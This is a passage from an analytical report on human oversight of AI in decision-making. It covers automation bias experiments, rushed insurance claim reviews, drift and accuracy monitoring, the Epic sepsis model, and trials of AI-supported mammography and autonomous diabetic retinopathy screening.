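The less experienced Norwegians seem to have kept part of their gain, but after adjustment for differences between the patients, nothing remained of it.

The Polish result may partly reflect a change in patients, since fewer of those examined after the AI arrived were women and more were sedated. The researchers adjusted for both, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remain, and notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Detection of advanced adenomas didn't change. In Norway, the AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have depended on it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, reports that a third study followed doctors at a single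 centre for three years and found no decline in their performance without AI. Developers of the system were on that study's research team. Together, the studies make a loss of skill plausible but far from certain. None of them tested doctors who had used AI for most of their careers or trained with it from the start.

### Seconds per case

A competent reviewer with good information still needs time. A 2023 ProPublica investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, described how the American health insurer used software to check each claim against a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Mismatches went to a company doctor, who could sign the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records that the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims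 this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said that the software did simple sorting without AI and sped up payment for common, fairly cheap tests. It also said that nobody went without care as a result, because the review took place after treatment. That last point is true but incomplete, because patients could still be left with the bill.

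Whether the software counts as AI matters little for oversight. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, whereas five-minute reviews would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. The doctors' signatures added nothing if the matching rule was correct, and 1.2 seconds wasn't enough to find the patients for whom it was wrong. But the signatures made software decisions look like doctors' judgements, so patients had less reason to question them.

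Less extreme time pressure may also do harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved an expert's estimate across a 25% threshold. It corrected an error 29 times and created one 38 times. Time pressure didn't change how often experts accepted wrong advice, but their estimates seemed to be further from the truth. Too little data remained to test this pattern statistically.

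### Overruling the wrong recommendations

Reviewers with the authority to overrule a system may use that authority badly. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether overseers correct discriminatory recommendations. About 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a biased one. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

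The Commission's accounts differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) says that overseers "largely ignored" the advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one. These can both be true, because if participants were choosing between two options, following the advice 55% of the time is only slightly more often than chance.

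The participants were therefore willing to reject advice, but they did not single out the bad advice. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are discriminatory, and overseers reject 45% of both kinds. They will stop 45 discriminatory recommendations, let 55 through, and reject 405 fair ones, which they may then replace with something worse because of their own biases. An agency would be wrong to report that 45% override rate as proof of vigorous oversight.

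Making the AI fairer reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. They had the authority to correct the system but little reason to do so. In many cases they probably also couldn't recognise discrimination from a single file, because a pattern of refusing foreign applicants shows up only when someone compares many decisions.

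### Does showing the confidence score help?

Showing reviewers how sure the system is can give them a reason to look more closely. Whether this helps depends on which errors they are meant to catch.

Suppose a reviewer answers a yes-or-no question and is right 85% of the time. The AI disagrees with her and shows a calibrated confidence of 60%. If their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right is

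(0.60 × 0.15) ÷ (0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.85) ≈ 21%,

so she should keep her own answer. If the AI shows 95%, the same calculation gives 77%, and she should change it. The score has helped her to reject a doubtful output, but it has also given her a good reason to accept every confident error. Even a perfectly rational reviewer will do this unless she has evidence strong enough to outweigh the score. Since a referral system already sends the doubtful outputs to people, displaying the score adds least where the danger is greatest.

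*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which people guessed strangers' incomes with help from an AI. They relied on the AI more when it showed high confidence and less when it showed low confidence, as they should, but their final accuracy didn't improve, partly because they had little knowledge of their own to add when the AI was unsure. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that neither confidence levels nor explanations significantly affected how well human-AI pairs performed across the experiments they pooled.

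Better evidence for medicine may come from a trial in progress, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). Doctors will see the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, and the researchers will measure whether they still accept wrong recommendations. The sponsor, Lahore University of Management Sciences, lists a start date of January 2026 and a target of 50 participants. The result will depend greatly on whether the signal is low when the recommendation is wrong. If the colours mark errors reliably, the trial will test how doctors respond to a good warning, but not how they behave when a wrong answer comes with a reassuring colour.

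### Ways to make review work better

A common proposal is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they can compare the two. This is not sufficient, because the dermatology physicians and the pathology experts both answered first and many still abandoned correct answers.

Its main benefit may be that it records each disagreement, so the operator can send the case to a second person instead of letting the first reviewer defer to the AI. In the dermatology experiment, at least 219 of the 736 answers (30%) would have needed a second opinion, which is expensive. This approach would also have missed any case where the physician and CORA independently chose the same wrong answer.

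Planted test cases give reviewers a reason to look for errors. The operator adds cases with known errors to a reviewer's queue and removes them before anyone acts on them. Airport security has long used a version of this, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If 2% of a queue is planted, a reviewer who checks 50 cases a day will see about one error a day instead of one a month. The operator also learns what share of errors she catches. If she finds 60 of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

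Planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes the operator has thought of. Reviewers may become good at spotting wrong doses because the tests contain them, but miss new kinds of error. Errors found in past audits are probably the best ones to plant, since the system has made them before.

Hospitals could protect doctors' skills by rotation, for example by having each doctor handle a tenth of cases with the AI switched off. This would keep doctors in practice and show whether their unassisted performance is slipping, though patients in those cases would go without a tool that may help them. Sánchez suggests measuring unassisted competence and the rate at which doctors overrule the AI, but says that both ideas still need testing. The override rate is of little use unless the operator also knows how many of the overrides were right, as the hiring and lending experiment shows.

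Limiting caseload is the simplest remedy, but it also conflicts most with the reason for automating. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. An operator that allows five minutes per review can refer only 96 cases to each reviewer in an eight-hour day. Referring 300 would leave about a minute and a half for each, so the operator has to set its referral threshold to stay within the limit.

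### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, law enforcement and health care, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains.

Most of Article 14 concerns how the provider designs the system. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

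These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers information, competence and authority fairly well, but it covers time much less and sets no minimum number of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection, judging by the 44 doctors in Pakistan, whose course had covered how to evaluate AI output.

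### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies. He argues that people can't do what the policies expect of them, for much the same reasons as in the experiments on automation bias. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed systems acceptable. An agency could not defend letting an unreliable algorithm decide who stays in prison, but it can say that the algorithm only advises a judge. If the judge then follows bad advice, the agency and the vendor can blame the judge. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say on whether to adopt the algorithm.

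One reply is that oversight sometimes works. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. This supports Green's demand for evidence more than it refutes him, because it shows that whether oversight works depends on the setting.

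Others accept the evidence of failure but want to fix the legal duty of human oversight. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, argues that the law should rely on human overseers only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in that use. His complaint that the Act gave no consideration to human error is too strong, since the draft already mentioned automation bias. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* proposes making tests of human oversight compulsory. It describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard a poor algorithm over several rounds, even after an explanation of how it worked.

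Gaube and colleagues share Green's worry that oversight can create an illusion of control. They offer a template in which an organisation writes down who monitors what, with which information, and who may intervene. When they applied the template to a hiring system, they found two official overseers, each of whom might leave a problem to the other. A written plan can expose gaps like this, but it can't show how many errors the overseers will catch.

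Before it switches a system on, an agency could test how many planted errors its own staff catch at their normal workload. The test would answer part of Green's objection at a modest cost. If the staff missed two-thirds of the errors, as the dermatology physicians did with CORA, the agency would have to justify the system on the assumption that most of its errors will take effect.

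## Detecting a decline in performance after deployment

Someone who reviews one case at a time is unlikely to notice that a system's error rate has risen from 5% to 7%. To detect such a decline, an operator has to track the system's decisions as a whole. Performance can fall because the cases change, for example when a clinic starts seeing older patients. It can also fall because the right answer changes for the same case, which statisticians call concept drift. Suppose a regulator warns that two common drugs are dangerous together, and 3% of the prescription renewals a system approves are for patients who take both. The next day, 3% of its approvals are newly wrong, although its inputs, outputs and confidence scores look the same as before.

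### What an operator can track

| What the operator tracks | What a change can reveal | How soon | What can go wrong while it stays steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as ages or missing fields | Different patients, a new scanner, a broken data feed | Hours or days | The right answer changes for the same inputs |
| Outputs, such as the share approved | A fault or a new version that shifts decisions | Hours or days | New wrong approvals and new wrong refusals cancel out |
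| Average confidence | More unfamiliar or ambiguous cases | Hours or days | Confident errors increase |
| Override rate | More disagreement between reviewers and the system | Days or weeks | Reviewers check less carefully as errors increase |
| Audited accuracy | A higher error rate | Weeks to years | Errors increase that auditors can't see in the file |
| Outcomes, such as hospital admissions | Actual harm | Months to years | Harm increases that nobody records or connects to the system |

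Inputs, outputs and confidence are cheap to track because nobody has to establish the right answer, but tracking them can trigger alarms when nothing is wrong. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, a hospital that compares 100,000 patients from last year with 100,000 from this year will probably detect a three-month difference in average age. A difference that small is unlikely to affect how well an AI reads scans. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes formal tests for drift, but notes that testing for concept drift requires correct answers collected after deployment, which are expensive and slow to obtain.

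A fall in the override rate is ambiguous too, because the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator that has no labels (correct answers) for its new cases can try to estimate accuracy from confidence scores. If the scores are calibrated, accuracy should equal average confidence. Suppose 600 of last month's 1,000 scans had a confidence of 0.99 and 400 had 0.85, which gives an estimated accuracy of 93.4%. If 400 scans have a confidence of 0.99 this month and 600 have 0.85, the estimate falls to 90.6%.

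A variant uses a cut-off. If the model was right on 92% of old cases with known answers, the developer sets the cut-off at the score that 92% of those cases exceeded. If only 85% of the new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy on them is 85%.

Both estimates assume that a model's errors have low confidence scores. *MANO* (2024), which proposes another such method, explains this by saying that misclassified cases tend to lie near the decision boundary, where a model switches from one answer to another. But the assumption comes from research in which the old and new data were of the same kind. It fails when a change in the data produces confident errors, and the estimate then stays high while accuracy falls.

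*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method of estimating a model's accuracy without labels works for every kind of shift. Each method depends on an assumption about how the data have changed.

Suppose a model flags every patient with a cough as having pneumonia. Last winter, 100 of 1,000 patients had a cough, and 30 of those had pneumonia, as did nine of the other 900. This winter, 200 of 1,000 have a cough. If pneumonia is as likely as before both in patients with a cough and in those without one, 68 patients have it and the model misses eight. If pneumonia has instead become more common, and coughs are as common as before both in patients with pneumonia and in those without it, about 183 patients have pneumonia and the model misses about 42. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so the only way to tell which has happened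 is to check some of the patients for pneumonia.

Conformal prediction, which outputs a list of possible answers, has a similar limit. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if inputs and labels can both shift without restriction, a method without new labels must add possibly spurious answers to its lists to guarantee that they include each answer at the promised rate when it is correct.

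### How many labelled cases it takes

Suppose the error rate was p₀ and has risen to p₁. The number of randomly chosen, correctly labelled cases needed to detect the rise is about

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The figures in the table apply when the operator audits a tenth of decisions.

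| Rise in error rate | Labelled cases | Decisions | Time at 20 decisions a day | Time at 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 185 | 1,850 | 3 months | 1 day |
| 5% to 7% | 1,030 | 10,300 | 17 months | 5 days |
| 1 to 2 per 1,000 | 9,900 | 99,000 | 13½ years | 7 weeks |

A small hospital or benefits office that makes 20 such decisions a day would take 17 months to detect a rise in its error rate from 5% to 7%, and would make about 200 extra errors in that time. Checking every case would cut this to less than two months, but would bring back the review it wanted to drop. An audit of this size would take 13 years to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 errors per 1,000, which makes it practically useless for that purpose because the software will have changed several times by then.

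These figures are optimistic because they assume the operator knows the old error rate exactly. If the operator has to estimate that rate from its own cases, detecting the rise from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200 labelled cases from before the change and another 2,200 from after it.

The operator also can't run the same test every month without adjusting it, since twelve tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Many hospitals use control charts, which plot a rate over time and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit, often set at three standard deviations. With 60 audited cases a month and a usual error rate of 5%, it would take nine errors in a month to raise an alarm. If the true error rate rose to 7%, the chance of an alarm in any given month would be only about 2%.

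Staged withdrawal of review, as in Utah, also relies on audits, but an audit meant to detect a decline has to continue for as long as the system runs and include confident cases. An operator may be tempted to measure accuracy from referred cases alone, because people already check those. Suppose a system refers 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly cases, and its provisional answer is wrong in 200 of those referred. If errors among the other 9,000 rise from 90 to 270, reviewers will still find only the 200 errors in the referred cases.

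An operator can audit a smaller share of the confident cases if it weights the results. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, 9,000 of them with high confidence. The operator checks all 1,000 of the others and finds 200 errors, then checks a random 450 of the confident cases and finds nine errors, or 2%. That implies about 180 errors among the 9,000, so the overall error rate is about 380 in 10,000, or 3.8%. Pooling the 1,450 checked cases without weighting would give a rate of 14%.

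### Missing and altered outcomes

Some outcomes never reach the operator, so monitoring outcomes has limits too, even though it seems to avoid those of an audit. If an agency wrongly refuses 100 claims and one in ten of those claimants appeals and wins, the agency learns of ten errors. If wrong refusals then double to 200 but a more confusing letter halves the share of claimants who appeal, the agency still learns of ten errors.

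Other outcomes are known too late to reveal a decline promptly. If a screening system misses a woman's cancer, she may not learn of it until years later. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking a substitute that is available sooner, such as how well a model built to predict 30-day survival predicts survival at five days. A drop in five-day performance would be an early warning, but the model could get worse at predicting later deaths without such a drop.

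An alert can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those would become seriously ill without extra treatment. Another 10 patients become seriously ill without being flagged. If doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 illnesses, only 20 of the 100 alerts look correct in the records, rather than 40. The model's measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, even though its predictions have not become worse.

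Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms, and the share of alerts that seemed right was about 65% too low. A hospital that trusted these figures might switch off a model because its alerts were leading to treatment that saved patients.

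The hospital could withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients, which would give a fair measurement but might deprive those patients of help. Ansari and colleagues instead propose adding back the illnesses that the alerts prevented. In the example, alerts prevented illness in 2% of all patients and flagged 10%, so the correction adds 2 ÷ 10, or 20 percentage points, to the observed 20% and recovers the true 40%. This requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, which is hard to get because doctors treat the sickest patients first. The method also handles only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it doesn't suit models that update their scores all day. If doctors act only on alerts, the illness rate among patients without an alert remains a valid measure.

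### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, including the University of Michigan's.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's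 *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the patients the model missed received antibiotics in time, which leaves about 680 whom the model missed and staff did not treat promptly.

This doesn't show that the model had got worse. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and treated the time a clinician acted as the onset. The Michigan group excluded scores recorded after clinicians had intervened, because a warning is of little use by then. A hospital that tracked only changes since its first month of using the model could have found its performance stable.

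Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the usual local tuning, and a threshold too low for doctors and nurses. Epic also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The objection about tuning is reasonable. But a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of cases and found at most 183 of those patients, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

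Epic had better evidence in studies of patient outcomes. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that another study, at MetroHealth in Ohio, found faster antibiotic treatment and better outcomes. A weak predictor can still help if it prompts staff to look at some patients sooner.

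Later tests of the original model mostly agreed with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens suggests that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' suspicions. Patients get blood cultures and antibiotics when someone already suspects an infection, so a model that uses such data can look accurate even when staff learn nothing new from it.

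In 2022, Epic released a revised model that uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis and that hospitals can tune on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested tuned versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
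| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model performed better than the old one at every site, but most flagged patients still didn't have sepsis. Thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one can't safely copy another's. The last row shows the number of patients who already had sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage, so the accuracy figures exclude these patients.

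Alerts may also have inflated these results. The study counted sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to order both. The 2026 group considers a large effect unlikely, because recorded sepsis rates didn't change and the old model had already been raising alerts at all four systems.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running an untuned copy of the new model at three Boston-area hospitals without showing staff its scores. Counting each of 31,951 hospital stays once, by its highest score, gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences.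 A hospital that changed its counting method halfway through the year could easily mistake the difference for a large drop in performance.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Who checks, and who would pay

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and another 18% didn't know. The share that said they had done so for all or most of their models was 58% overall, and seems to have been 62% among hospitals in a larger system and 38% among independent ones.

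Even these figures may be too high. Hospitals reported on themselves, only about half of those surveyed responded, and the question combined "evaluation or monitoring", so a single check in the first month would count. However, the share of hospitals that had checked the accuracy of all or most models on their own patients rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

Money seems to partly explain the gap between hospitals, as Healthcare Dive reports. Labelling 1,030 cases at five minutes each takes a clinician 86 hours whatever the hospital's size, and a small hospital has fewer patients over whom to spread the cost.

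Hospitals could share the work of monitoring, but Price points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that a hospital that notices a problem has no obvious way to tell others. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes periodic retests, which would become less frequent for devices that prove stable. The retests would not require manufacturers to reveal their code or hospitals to hand over patient data. Paragon also proposes monitoring clinical outcomes for devices whose outputs are inherently unpredictable.

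If 20 hospitals each labelled 52 cases, together they would have enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% that affected them all, such as one caused by a faulty update. It would be reasonable for the vendor to pay for this labelling, since it makes the updates and earns money from every customer. But if the error rate at one hospital jumped from 5% to 25%, the average across all 20 would rise only to 6%. To find a local failure, each hospital would still have to label some of its own cases, and the smallest would probably need outside funding.

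## Medicine: what trials and authorised autonomous systems show

Medicine has some of the most direct evidence on reducing human review, because several health services have used AI on large numbers of patients and recorded the results. In some, AI advises a clinician who still decides every case. In others, an AI score determines how much human review a case gets. In a few, AI issues a result that no clinician checks. The largest trials concern the first two arrangements, so they are weaker evidence about the third than their size suggests.

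### A tag and an alert in German screening

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The AI came from Vara, whose earlier software Leibig's group had tested on old mammograms. The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations, a little over half, as "normal". If a radiologist saw nothing wrong in an examination that the AI rated highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the region.

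Radiologists chose for each examination whether to open the AI viewer, so women were not randomly assigned to AI. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers opened the viewer. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

These results depend heavily on the adjustment. Before it, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had *more* recalls, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Some radiologists had been reading the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switching to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read either way. They also tested the method on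 a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The correction therefore seems sound, but a moderate bias could remain undetected.

The alerts account for much of the benefit. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. It isn't yet known how many of the 1,156 alerts they rejected were also right.

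The "normal" tags are more relevant to removing human review. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with the tag, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations it rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The gap could be due to chance or to which examinations radiologists chose to read with AI. It would also fit with the tag making them less careful, since they averaged 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the others.

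If so, the programme would miss more than 20 cancers by leaving tagged examinations unread. Even 2.3 per 10,000 is well below the referral threshold of 20 per 10,000 in the earlier cost example, although neither estimate includes cancers that the radiologists also missed. Radiologists read every scan, but Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Reading would have fallen by 57%, recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher.

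### A Swedish trial of one reader or two

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

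*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, in groups of about 53,000 women each. They recalled 1,110 women with AI support and 1,027 without it. They did 61,248 readings with AI support, 44% fewer than the 109,692 without it. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial shows that AI can often replace the *second* reader. Because the trial tested the AI's score and marks together, it can't show how well a single radiologist would have done without the marks.

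A higher detection rate isn't necessarily good for patients, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the AI passed. The worst plausible result would be about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women.

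Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with the same specificity, but sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening, including any that were harmless. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screening rounds. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next round or later, or not at all. Finding them early may well save lives, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, but the trial hasn't shown that yet.

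In PRAIM, more than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. MASAI's result is more encouraging on this point.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

The Spanish trial mentioned earlier came closer to removing radiologists. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, tested AI-based and ordinary reading in parallel on 31,301 women. Under the AI method, the software labelled 19,917 examinations normal without human review, and two radiologists read the other 11,384 with AI support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.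 But two radiologists also read every examination in the ordinary way, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

| | PRAIM, Germany | MASAI, Sweden | Spanish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 461,818 | 105,934 | 31,301 |
| How AI and standard reading were compared | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Random assignment of women | Both methods applied to every woman |
| Radiologists reading each scan under the AI method | Two | One or two | None or two |
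| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 | 15% higher with AI; 6.3 without |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with AI and without | 37.4 and 38.3 | 20.9 and 19.4 | Nearly 15% higher with AI; 48 without |
| Change in number of readings | None | −44% | −64% |

The Spanish figures amount to roughly 30 more cancers detected and somewhat over 200 more recalls, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. That ratio is much the same as under standard reading, so the higher recall rate seems reasonable. As in the German simulation, the gain in detection must come from the examinations that people still read.

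*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) simulated repeated rounds of screening for 10,000 women. AI alone missed 85 cancers and raised 4,097 false alarms. AI with one radiologist missed 131 and raised 1,225, while two radiologists missed 144 and raised 1,761. These results follow directly from the accuracy figures put into the model, including a specificity of 89% for AI alone and 97% for AI with a radiologist. If those figures are right, the radiologist helps mainly by rejecting the AI's false alarms, but also rejects some correct alarms.

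Professional opinion is still against having AI read mammograms without radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, supports AI as a second reader but concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to justify replacing the radiologist. The review predates MASAI's interval-cancer results, but radiologists read every scan in that trial, so the results don't change this conclusion. In the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, published in *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) describe AI as an optional aid that a radiologist may always overrule.

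### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment usually prevents this, but fewer than half of American patients have the recommended eye examinations. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, lets an ordinary clinic do the test. A staff member photographs each retina twice, and in under a minute the software reports whether the patient has "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy. If so, the patient should see an eye specialist. If not, the patient should repeat the test in 12 months, according to the maker's page, Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*.

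In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the main evidence, a trial of 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The researchers compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had better photographs and an additional kind of scan. They locked the software before the trial began. At least one of them was affiliated with its maker, then called IDx.

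| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports disease | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software reports no disease | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The software found 87% of the patients with disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. Of the 581 people it classified as having no significant disease, 25 did have it, or about one in 23. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard, so a specialist appointment would not necessarily have been more accurate.

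A separate algorithm checks the photographs before the diagnosis. It alerts the operator within seconds if an image is blurred or badly lit, or shows the wrong part of the retina. The operator can try again, and after three failures the software recommends drops to widen the pupils. About 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and 24% needed drops. For 33 people (4%), the software still reported insufficient image quality, and ten of them had the disease.

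This route catches doubt about the photograph but not about the diagnosis. The 25 patients whom the software missed were confident errors, as defined earlier, because their images were acceptable and they got a plain negative result. Their main protection is next year's test. If each test independently missed 13% of cases, two in a row would both miss fewer than 2%. But the second test may well repeat the first one's mistake, although the disease becomes easier to detect as it gets worse.

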